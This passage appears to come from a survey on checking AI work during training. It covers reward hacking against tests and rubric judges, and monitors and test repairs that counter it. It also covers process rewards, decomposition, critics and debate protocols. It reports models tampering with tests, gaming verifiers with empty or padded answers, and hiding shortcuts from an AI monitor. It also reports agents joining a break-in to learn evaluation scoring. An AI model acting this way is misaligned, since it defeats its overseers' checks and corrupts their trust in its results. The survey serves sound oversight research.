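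Only the two behaviors that brought in a solution from outside were associated with a higher pass rate. The team concludes that closing off the environment had removed much of the benefit of the other behaviors. That is plausible, but agents may tamper with tests mainly when they are stuck, in which case a low pass rate would not show that tampering fails.

The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, web access and edited files, and lowers the reward when it finds a known shortcut. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examined new attempts for unfamiliar shortcuts, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, passes that used a shortcut fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent of attempts, and honest passes rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent.

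The two kinds of pass add up to 68.8 percent without the monitor and 61.1 percent with it. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the worse model. These figures are less reliable because the monitor itself does the counting, so a pass that uses a shortcut missing from its list counts as honest.

### Rule-based and model-based verifiers

Making a verifier more accurate can also make it easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, using math problems with short answers. More than 99 percent of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected about 14 percent of right answers, and a larger share when the answers came from stronger models.

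The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. A model trained with this combination averaged 58.3 percent on six math benchmarks, compared with 55.1 percent when trained with rules alone. They then trained the small model specifically to check answers. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, the share of correct ones it accepted rose from 49 to 62 percent, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68 to 73 percent.

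This more accurate checker failed when used as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the model's reward jumped, but its score from GPT-4o, which independently graded a sample of its answers, did not. The model had learned to submit nearly empty or meaningless answers that the checker accepted, and training eventually collapsed. Training with the less accurate version of the checker did not have this problem.

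More accurate checkers are not always easier to exploit. The most accurate one in the study recognized 86 percent of the right answers that the rules had rejected, and the researchers saw no exploitation when they trained with it. When they tested the checkers on 13 kinds of worthless answer, one of the more accurate checkers accepted about 1 percent or less of each kind they highlight. That checker gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, which may leave less for misleading text to disrupt. Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of either result, so developers have to test for exploitation separately.

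The direction of a verifier's errors is more informative. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* trained models to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which facts had mattered, so the researchers knew the true score of every attempt, even when a flawed verifier set the reward. One flawed verifier checked whether the facts in an explanation were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The models learned to pad their explanations with irrelevant facts, in one case citing eight facts where three would have been enough. The average reward ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87.

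Flaws in a verifier that left its ranking of explanations mostly intact did no harm. Before training, the researchers could predict the kind of failure, but not how much damage it would do, from how often the verifier preferred padded or wrong explanations to better ones and whether it gave too much credit. A developer could run the same test on a judge of market studies by adding irrelevant sources to a good study and checking whether the score rises.

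### Training on a rubric

Rubrics give too much credit in a similar way, since they mostly list things that an answer should include. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, 90 percent of the weight was on such criteria, and less than 9 percent was on avoiding errors and other undesirable content. They measured exploitation of the judge as the share of criteria newly satisfied according to the training judge that three stronger judges all rejected. With a weak training judge, the share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With a strong one, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not grow.

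Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical rubrics with a cheap AI judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, about 20 times as expensive, graded the model on a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. After 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31 percent and began to fall, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

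The researchers blame criteria that never change and that recur across tasks, such as "well-organized." A model that learns to open every answer with a tidy summary can satisfy that criterion everywhere. Li and colleagues found that flaws spread in this situation. To counter this, the researchers removed a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no single trick would raise the reward every time. Removing about half reduced the decline on science questions from 21.5 to 16.4 points, which slowed the exploitation but did not stop it.

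*RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in an AI judge to study how training exploits them. Some failures only appear in practice. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent trained with the benchmark's own verifier as the reward learned to overwhelm the AI judge with needlessly complex text. Adding a style check stopped this.

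### Repairing the verifier during training

Developers who catch a model exploiting a test can penalize the attempt, discard it or fix the test. Lu and colleagues compared these responses on 256 coding projects in which they had planted eight kinds of flaw. The model was small, and its earlier training had included 3,000 examples of exploits so that it would start to cheat early. The table shows how often it passed the tests during training without solving the task, and what share of 120 new tasks it solved honestly at least once in eight attempts.

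| Response to exploits | Exploited attempts | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalize what an AI monitor finds in the reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalize what a program finds by running the code | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Remove the affected tasks | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Ignore the affected attempts | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair each task's tests before training | 37.2% | 20.8% |
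| Repair before training and extend repairs to similar tasks | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training and extend repairs to similar tasks | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The AI monitor's penalties trained the model to hide its shortcuts by describing them as routine engineering, and the monitor soon caught fewer than 1 percent of them. This is also a reason for caution about the Qwen Team's monitor, although that one reads the agent's actions as well as its explanations.

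Penalties based on running the code were much harder to evade, but they also fell on correct programs that ran slowly. Removing the affected tasks left only 5 of the 256 tasks by step 55, because the detector's false alarms added up over many attempts.

The most successful method leaves the reward for the exploit in place, so the model gains nothing by hiding it, and repairs the test for later attempts:

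1. A program flags an attempt that passed suspiciously, for example by reading files it should not need.
2. A second AI model proposes a change to the tests.
3. The change takes effect only if the task description and existing checks are intact, the exploit now fails, and a known good solution still passes.
4. The system tries the same repair on similar projects.

The third step also guards against false alarms. The detector wrongly flagged correct work 448 times, and the system rejected every proposed repair, because no change could block one correct solution and still accept another that behaved the same way. Some tests covered only two or three cases, and although the model could not tamper with them, it learned formulas that were right for just those cases. For these, the system ran accepted programs on new inputs and added tests where their outputs differed. Exploitation fell from 22.3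 to 2.1 percent.

Repairs work best when made early. When the researchers started from a model that already exploited tests heavily, repairs eliminated exploits on the training tasks within two steps, but the model still cheated in 86 percent of attempts on new tasks that had flaws. These results come from short runs on Python projects with a model far smaller than current leading ones, and the researchers designed most of the flaws.

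### Training a critic against the generator

Developers can train the verifier to look for weaknesses in the generator's work, instead of waiting for the generator to find a flaw in the verifier. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a second model, the critic, reads each answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date in a biography. An outside validator then checks that one point. The critic earns a reward if it is right, and the generator earns the reward if the critic is wrong. Both models keep learning, so the critic can adapt as the generator's mistakes change.

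Checking only one point per answer saves a lot of work. In a test on short biographies, where the validator compared claims with Wikipedia, RLAC's generator reached 88.9 percent factual accuracy after about 77,000 checks, while a method that checked every claim reached 86.7 percent after 439,000.

To see whether the critic had to keep learning, the researchers froze it in some runs. In a coding experiment, the critic proposed tests that the generator's program might fail. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent. For a critic that kept learning, the share stayed above 39 percent. Freezing the critic made little difference to the final programs. On one coding benchmark, the generator scored 91.5 percent before training, 92.1 percent after training with the frozen critic, and 93.3 percent after training with the critic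 that kept learning.

In the biographies, the share of correct claims was slightly higher with a frozen critic than with one that kept learning, 82.5 against 81.7 percent. This was misleading because the generator achieved it by making fewer claims, with about 18 correct ones per biography instead of 22.

A verifier and the model it checks can also both go wrong when they train together. *V1* (2026) trains one model to both write and judge programs, and warns that such a model can drift into writing empty or obviously broken programs because these are easy to judge. To prevent this, *V1* trains the judging skill only on pairs that include at least one correct program.

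RLAC also depends entirely on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the generator became slightly less accurate than before training. For a market study, a validator could confirm that a price was wrong but not settle how much the plumbing matters, so training on an objection about the plumbing would reward whichever side the validator happened to rule for.

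### Checks that stay hidden

Hiding the expected results from an agent prevents it from copying them. In the long coding benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, the verifier rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or change the score. Agents may look for such information. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

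Hiding the expected results from a model does not prevent it from exploiting the check during training, because over thousands of attempts the reward still reinforces whatever the check accepts by mistake. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically that a developer generally cannot detect these mistakes from the information that training itself produces, since a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a right one. They propose auditing some answers independently and using the results to correct the training. In experiments, this reduced the number of accepted errors and increased the number of correct answers.

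A developer can also keep a second judge out of the reward and use it only to decide when to stop training. In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge's scores would have led a developer to stop after about 240 steps, while the training judge's scores never gave a reason to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no second judge. They measured how readily the model would produce, without seeing the rubric, the answers it gives when it can see the rubric. In all four of their runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores.

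### Can a fixed reward keep working?

The Qwen Team concludes from its experiments that no fixed reward can remain effective as the model's abilities grow, so developers have to keep improving the verifier along with the generator. The experiments do not test this directly, because they compare a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor at all. A monitor with a fixed list of shortcuts might have done almost as well.

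The frozen critic in *RLAC* and the fixed rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* support the claim that models can learn to exploit a fixed verifier. A fixed verifier can also become less useful without being exploited. The math checkers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected more correct answers as models improved. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a verifier that checked only the final decision soon accepted every attempt, leaving the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps.

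However, a fixed reward can last through a training run. Mahmoud and colleagues used a strong judge that never changed, and exploitation of its errors did not grow. The repairs that Lu and colleagues made before training held up nearly as well as repairs made during it, once the system had extended the earlier repairs to similar tasks. With repairs during training, the model solved only six more of the 120 new tasks, which could be chance. But the models in these experiments were small and did not improve very much, so the results leave open whether a fixed reward would last through several generations of stronger models.

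The claim is too strong for tasks with a complete and correct specification. Barring the occasional kernel bug, Lean can check a proof from any future model by the same rules, though developers will need harder theorems as the old ones become easy. The claim is much more convincing for verifiers that check only part of what people want, because a stronger model has more ways to satisfy that part while neglecting the rest.

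Improving such a verifier requires a better source of judgment than the verifier. Lu and colleagues relied on solutions they knew to be good, and Wu and colleagues relied on Wikipedia. A developer who trains a model on market studies has neither, and would need experts to reread some of the highest-scoring studies, where the model is most likely to have exploited the verifier.

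## Breaking long work into steps that can be checked

An expert checking a high-scoring market study has to reread forty pages, and any figure in them may rest on an earlier mistake. Checking would be easier if the agent delivered the study in small parts and someone reviewed each part before the agent built on it.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, gets each one right 99 percent of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a run without any is

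0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose a check after each step catches 90 percent of the mistakes and the agent repairs them. Only 0.1 percent of steps then still contain a mistake, and the chance of finishing all 100 steps with no mistakes left rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

Checking each step also saves work. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step of a 100-step task right. If a perfect check comes only at the end and the agent starts over after every failure, it needs about 273 steps on average to finish. With a perfect check after each step, it repeats only the step that failed and needs about 101. For a 1,000-step task, the averages are about 23 million and 1,010.

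Real chains of steps can go wrong more often than this calculation predicts. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, linked grade-school math problems so that each answer became an input to the next problem. The small model they tested solved 82.8 percent of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 68.5 percent of two-problem chains and 56.8 percent of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1 and 20.1 percent. The researchers conclude that chains require skills that single problems don't, such as keeping track of earlier results. A check on a step therefore has to cover whether the step used the right inputs and whether the work on them was correct.

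### Milestones with their own checks

A milestone is an intermediate product that someone can check before the work is finished, like the separately tested steps in Zeng and colleagues' coding benchmark. For the market study, one milestone could be a table of rivals' prices, each with a working link.

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, used such checks in training. A program searches the record of an agent's run for things it can check on their own, such as a quotation, a sum or a version of some code. It looks for the quotation in the source, recomputes the sum or reruns the code's tests, and credits the score to the step that produced the item. The reward for the whole run is

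R = *w*E + (1 − *w*)P

Here E is the score for the final answer, P is the total of the step scores, and *w* is the weight on the final answer. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so an agent cannot collect unlimited reward by adding more correct sums.

The step scores matter most when all attempts at a task succeed or all fail. A reward based only on the final answer then gives the model nothing to learn from, but the step scores can still separate careful attempts from careless ones. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, a small model trained with step scores got 60.2 percent right, compared with 57.7 percent for one trained on final answers alone.

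The gain is modest, and Xu and colleagues stress that passing a check establishes only the property it tests. An accurate quotation, for example, can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The choice of *w* also matters. After an initial phase that rewarded only final answers, the researchers drew *w* at random between 0 and 1. Because *w* averaged one half, a wrong answer whose steps all passed their checks then earned as much, on average, as a right answer whose steps all failed.

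### Models that score each step

Many steps have no automatic check. For these, developers can train a process reward model, which scores the latest step based on the task and the steps taken so far. Training requires examples of good and bad steps. People can label each step by hand, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that this costs far more than labeling only the final answers.

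Sampling continuations is a cheaper way to label the steps of short problems. A program takes a solution up to a given step, has a model finish it several times, and uses the share of right answers as the step's score. If seven of eight continuations from step 4 reach the right answer but only one of eight from step 5 does, step 5 probably contains a mistake.

This method needs a known final answer, and it measures the chance of success after a step more than whether the step is correct. A wrong step can score well if the model usually recovers from it. The method also needs much more computation as tasks get longer. Labeling one 100-step run with eight continuations from every step would take about 40,000 further steps. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, call the method impractical for long tasks.

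Other methods train a model to judge steps using only final results. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge each step and the final answer, but rewards it only for its verdict on the final answer. The model's verdicts on the steps also improved. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that learned verifiers can make an existing training target more informative without changing its source, so a company without graded market studies could not train a step judge this way.

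Developers also have to combine the step scores into one score for the run. According to *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which trains a process reward model for data analysis, they usually take the sum or the mean. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.1, the mean is 0.87, even though the low-scoring step may contain a mistake that ruined the result. Taking the lowest score makes the mistake visible, but a single misjudged step can then give a good run a low score.

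Process reward models are also easy to mislead. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public ones on math solutions, making changes that did not affect whether the solutions were correct. Some models were most sensitive to a step's position and others to extra steps. The most accurate model on ordinary solutions was not necessarily the most robust to these changes.

Training on step scores makes this worse. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model on hard competition problems with step scores as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while the model got fewer than 4 percent of the answers right. The researchers attribute about 43 percent of the gain in reward to style. With one process reward model, the trained model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. With another, which took a solution's lowest step score as its overall score, it learned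 to write very little, since a step with almost no content contains no error. The problems were probably too hard for such a small model under any reward, so the step scores don't fully explain the low accuracy. But a developer who watched only the scores would have thought training was going well.

### Predicting the result of an unfinished run

A developer may want to know early whether a long run is worth continuing. Yao and colleagues studied this for coding agents, using a system that works in rounds:

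1. The agent makes several partial attempts at a task.
2. A language model compares them and writes a rubric for this task and stage. It draws on lessons from earlier tasks, where test results showed which attempts had succeeded.
3. An AI judge scores each unfinished attempt against the rubric.
4. The agent continues the most promising attempts and abandons those that have become worse.

The researchers tested the system on SWE-bench Verified with two models. With Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the system's top-ranked attempt out of eight solved 67.6 percent of the tasks. Choosing an attempt at random solved 58.6 percent, and always choosing the best attempt would have solved 76.2 percent. The best rival method, which judged finished attempts, solved 63.4 percent. When the system worked in rounds of only 20 steps, it still did slightly better than that rival while using 15 percent as many tokens,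 the units of text that a model processes.

The early scores also worked as a training reward. A small model trained on scores given after 40 steps solved 51.6 percent of new tasks, compared with 49.7 percent for one trained on the test results of finished runs. The difference is small, and the reported margins of error don't include variation between training runs. The clearer gain was in token use, which fell by about half.

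Early prediction works partly because the agents rarely gave up a mistaken first idea about what caused a bug, though they did recover from small errors, such as opening the wrong file. An agent that revised its ideas more often would be harder to predict. During training, the early scores agreed with the final tests on only 60.9 percent of the pairs of attempts that the researchers compared. That accuracy is high enough for deciding where to use computing power, but far too low for deciding whether to accept a repair.

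### People who judge only small parts

Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve or judge a hard problem by dividing it into pieces, each small enough for someone to handle without seeing the rest. Recursive reward modeling applies a similar idea to training. People first train models on small tasks, and then use those models to help judge larger ones. Debate between AI systems narrows a dispute to one small point, in the hope that a person can judge it.

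In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach on novels. They split each book into short sections. A version of GPT-3 summarized the sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a single summary of the book. People wrote and compared summaries to train the model, but for each one they considered only the text the model had been asked to summarize. Collecting judgments from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

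The researchers had two people read each of 40 popular new books in full and rate the final summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored a 6, but on average they were much worse than those written by people. Summaries of whole books were also rated lower than any of the smaller tasks, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary. Current models write much better summaries and can read a whole novel at once, so the ratings don't show how well they would do. The gap between the ratings for the parts and the whole matters more, because the people who judged the parts could not have seen it.

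The research organization Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step. An expert read a film review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each participant estimated how likely their step's conclusion was, given the evidence shown. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

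With the most favorable settings, this procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. People who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. But Ought chose the favorable settings after seeing the data, and with another setting only 60 percent of the accepted claims were true. Participants also disagreed widely about the same step.

Most of the false claims that participants accepted lacked some of the evidence they needed. One was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points showed that the reviewer was glad the film had spread, but not that its politics were the reason, and the participants overlooked the gap. The opposing expert could respond only with quotations, which cannot show that evidence is missing.

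### When sound steps do not fit together

Checking every step separately can miss an error in how the steps combine. Tiwari and colleagues showed an extreme case by attaching solutions to unrelated questions. One of their process reward models usually still gave high scores, probably because each step looked valid on its own.

Some steps cannot be judged without the rest of the work. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for "their hand" at a dance, and a model given only that passage summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also point out that a slowly growing love or resentment may consist of details too small to appear in any chapter summary, and that the importance of a detail in a mystery may not become clear until the end.

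Other requirements apply only to the work as a whole. The market study's demand chapter might assume a price of 300 euros while its profit chapter assumes 450. Each chapter could pass its own check, but the study would predict sales at one price and income at another. A program can compare assumptions between chapters if someone has listed them. But people rarely write down every assumption, and the number of possible conflicts grows quickly, since ten chapters form 45 pairs.

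Fixed milestones also cause problems when the plan has to change. Suppose the agent learns halfway through that most of the likely buyers rent their homes and that many landlords restrict new appliances. It should drop the planned survey of homeowners and study leases instead. If the milestones still include the survey, the agent gets more credit for finishing work that no longer matters. Someone has to look at the whole project and judge whether the change of plan is sensible or an excuse for skipping a hard step.

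### Which step earned the result

Credit assignment is the problem of finding which steps made a long run succeed or fail. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that this is hard because one early decision can cause a run of hundreds of steps to fail.

*LongRCA Bench* (2026) measured how well AI systems can find the decision that caused the failure in 1,140 failed runs annotated by people. The best method retrieved evidence from the record and checked whether each error was new or inherited from earlier instructions. It identified the exact step in 24.1 percent of the runs, compared with 13.2 percent for the best other method using the same model.

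Part of the difficulty is that there may be no single right answer to which step caused a failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that labels for the faulty step are costly and ambiguous, and that several steps may cause a failure together. Suppose an agent uses a survey of homeowners in step 12 with a warning that it excludes tenants, then deletes the warning in step 60 to save space. Neither step would have done much damage on its own.

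A reward based only on the result gives every step the same credit, so useless steps in a successful run become more likely along with the useful ones. This noise averages out over many successes, but long tasks produce few. The model that Motwani and colleagues tested solved only 3.6 percent of five-problem chains. At that rate, about three quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them.

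The researchers got around this by training on single problems first and then on gradually longer chains, still rewarding only the final answer. The model then scored 9.8 percent on five-problem chains, compared with 1.5 percent when it trained only on chains of that length. Under simplified assumptions, they also prove that the number of attempts needed per training step grows exponentially with task length if training starts at full length. It grows only in proportion to task length if the tasks get longer gradually or if every step earns its own reward. This method works well for math problems with known answers that a program can link together, but nobody can assemble a market study from smaller ones in the same way.

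The best way to divide the reward may depend on the size of the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports evidence that smaller models benefit from rewards that change in stages, while larger ones learn faster from simpler, frequent rewards.

### Rewarding the steps or the result

A model rewarded for results can learn any method that passes the final check, whether that means copying a fix from the internet or discovering a good method that nobody expected. A model rewarded for its steps learns to work in ways the step judge approves of. This can prevent shortcuts, but it can also discourage an unusual method that would have worked, or teach the model to produce approved steps that don't solve the task.

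*A Survey of Process Reward Models* concludes that step scores are noisier than rewards for final answers and easier to exploit, for example by adding long but empty steps. That comparison assumes that someone knows the right final answer, but nobody does for the market study, so a developer training on such work has to reward either the process or a reader's opinion of the finished study.

The developer can still choose what the step checks do. The monitor in *The Verification Horizon*, for example, penalizes shortcuts but does not reward the agent for following an approved procedure. The agent is therefore free to change its plan and cannot raise its score by adding harmless steps. But such penalties cannot show whether an honest run is making progress.

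### A literature review in three parts

Suppose the appliance company wants to advertise that its countertop dishwasher saves water, and asks an agent to review studies comparing dishwashers with hand washing. The work divides naturally into search, extraction and synthesis.

| Part | What a check can settle | What stays hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Each paper exists and meets the criteria | Whether relevant papers are missing |
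| Extraction | Each figure matches the page it came from | Figures that need interpretation |
| Synthesis | The averages are right and each sentence matches a study | What the studies justify together |

Confirming that the agent found every relevant paper is harder than checking the ones it found. The company can estimate how many are missing by running two separate searches. Suppose one finds 40 relevant papers, the other finds 30, and 24 appear in both. The second search found 60 percent of the papers from the first, so it probably found about 60 percent of all relevant papers, which puts the total near 50. Together the searches found 46, so about four are missing. This estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same kind of paper, such as those published only in Japanese.

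Step-by-step checks work best for extraction. If the agent records ten figures from each of the 46 papers and gets 99 percent right, four or five of the 460 entries will be wrong. A check that compares each entry with the cited page and catches 90 percent of the mistakes would leave about one wrong entry in every two reviews. Some entries need more thought, for example when one paper reports water use per load and another per place setting.

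The conclusion of the synthesis can be wrong even if every sentence supporting it is accurate. The agent might report that dishwashers used less water in 41 of the 46 studies. But if 40 of the studies tested full-size machines with full loads, this is weak evidence about a small machine that someone living alone runs half empty. A reader notices this only by comparing the test conditions with the company's product.

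Once someone has noticed the problem, the agent can turn it into a checkable step by recording machine size and load for every study and searching again for papers on small machines. This may mean redoing extraction that had already passed its checks. The company would still have only a handful of relevant studies, and manufacturers may have paid for some of them. A program can recalculate the average without each study in turn to see whether one of them drives the result, but it cannot decide whether six small studies are enough to support the advertisement.

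## AI critics and debate as help for a weaker judge

Another AI model could have flagged that most of the studies in the appliance company's literature review tested full-size machines. Someone at the company would then only have had to confirm the objection, as in Christiano's proposal for a second AI that searches for flaws. If this works in general, people could judge work they could neither produce nor check alone, and a weaker model could grade a stronger one, which developers would need if they use existing models to train more capable ones.

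### Critiques that a person can check

A critique names specific flaws in a piece of work so that someone else can check them. Suppose a critic model returns six objections to a market study, each with a page number and a source, and an expert needs 20 minutes to check each one. The expert spends two hours checking the objections instead of eight reviewing the whole study.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticize summaries by imitating human critiques. With the models' help, people found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. Although their summaries were harder to criticize, larger models were better than smaller ones at criticizing their own work on most tasks. The results suggested that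 even large models may contain information about problems that they leave out of their critiques.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained language models to critique code, using human ratings as the reward. When the code contained errors that a model had made in ordinary use, people preferred the critic's comments to a human reviewer's in 63 percent of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, but they sometimes reported nonexistent bugs. Human reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

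Those models are far behind current ones, but a critic can still miss a flaw or invent one. A reviewer who knows the subject can dismiss an invented flaw, but one who doesn't may reject good work because of it, unless the model that produced the work has a chance to answer.

### Debate as a game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI agents to debate each other in a zero-sum game. The agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that lying is a losing strategy, because the opponent can point to the false step and the judge has to check only that step.

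Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one model has written a large change to a company's software and another reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder goes through the function step by step to defend the value.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a function from an outside library.
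4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library, which the documentation doesn't describe.

The judge has to find out only which version the company runs, and can ignore the rest of the code.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how far debate could extend a judge's reach. A judge who reads an answer directly can settle questions in NP, where a "yes" can come with evidence that is quick to check. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

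Debate can settle questions for which the written evidence would be too long for a judge to check. Suppose two players take turns in a board game that lasts 40 moves, with ten options at each, and the question is whether the first player can force a win. Written evidence for "yes" would need a winning answer to every possible reply, which makes 10²⁰ lines of play. In a debate, the agent that answers "yes" plays first against the agent that answers "no." If both play perfectly, the winner has given the right answer, and the judge has watched only 40 moves.

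*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a later theoretical paper, measures the judge's effort by how much of the transcript the judge has to read. It concludes that reading a small amount is enough even for complex questions.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. With six pixels, it identified 59.4 percent of the digits without debate and 88.9 percent when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. Unlike debaters who use words and can say something false, these agents could not fake a pixel.

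### Flaws that neither debater can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human debaters and judges, largely on physics questions. Debaters who had to defend a wrong answer avoided precise statements, or changed what they claimed to have meant once the opponent attacked. Barnes and Christiano wrote new rules against these tactics. One rule, in the version for AI debaters, lets one side question a saved copy of its opponent about an ambiguous statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it cannot pick the most convenient meaning.

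No rule stopped obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments where a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. Suppose the question is whether a very large number has prime factors other than itself. The honest debater can prove that it does without finding any, because there are fast tests for whether a number is prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but finding out which could require factoring the number, which neither debater can do. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one can say the same about the honest proof.

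Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably learn to recognize this trick, but they believe they could build less obvious versions for every physics question they studied. In these versions, a debater chooses a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater assumes the claim is true, builds on it, and repeats this until the answer follows. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false.

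Experts often know that something is wrong without being able to say where. A retail expert may be confident that a forecast is twice as high as it should be, because similar products have sold badly, and still be unable to find the faulty claim among 200 plausible ones. Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. In the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano laid out, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a small claim to rule for the honest side. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

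The PSPACE result doesn't rule this out because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters are limited, as real ones are, a judge can trust only claims that the debaters have the computing power to verify. In theory, this shrinks the class of problems the judge can check from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can make random choices.

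### Prover–estimator debate

One response, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), changes the rules so that the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, so they lose much of the saving from examining only one part.

The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues keeps that saving. The opponent, called the estimator, has to say only how likely each claim is to be true, without finding the false one:

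1. The prover answers the question and splits the argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability.
3. The prover picks one subclaim to examine and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits this subclaim into smaller ones and the estimator gives new probabilities. If these contradict the earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains and the estimator loses.
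5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last small claim, and the program compares the estimator's probability with that judgment.

The prover also gets a starting reward, which is higher on average when the estimator thinks the prover's answer is likely to be right.

In the factoring example, a dishonest prover might split the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that each is empty, though one contains a factor. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover cannot find the false claim either, so it will probably pick a range that is empty, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits again, the next error is about 1 point, so it gains almost nothing from these errors.

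Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover in this game, some estimator with not much more computing power can keep the prover from gaining on average by giving wrong answers. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

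Suppose a literature review concludes that most of 12 studies found that dishwashers save water, based on its count of eight that did. This conclusion is false only if the review misreported at least two of the eight. If each has a 5 percent chance of being misreported, the chance that at least two were is at most 20 percent, however the errors are related. A conclusion that depends on 12 claims all being true is much less stable. With the same doubt about each claim, it could have up to a 60 percent chance of being wrong.

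A market study contains both stable and unstable arguments. Its evidence that people want the machine may come from many sources, but its profit forecast multiplies several estimates, so one bad estimate can turn a profit into a loss. If the honest prover cannot find a stable argument for a true conclusion, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof checker such as Lean could handle precise mathematical claims, leaving debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. The profit forecast fits neither category because it is a precise calculation with uncertain inputs.

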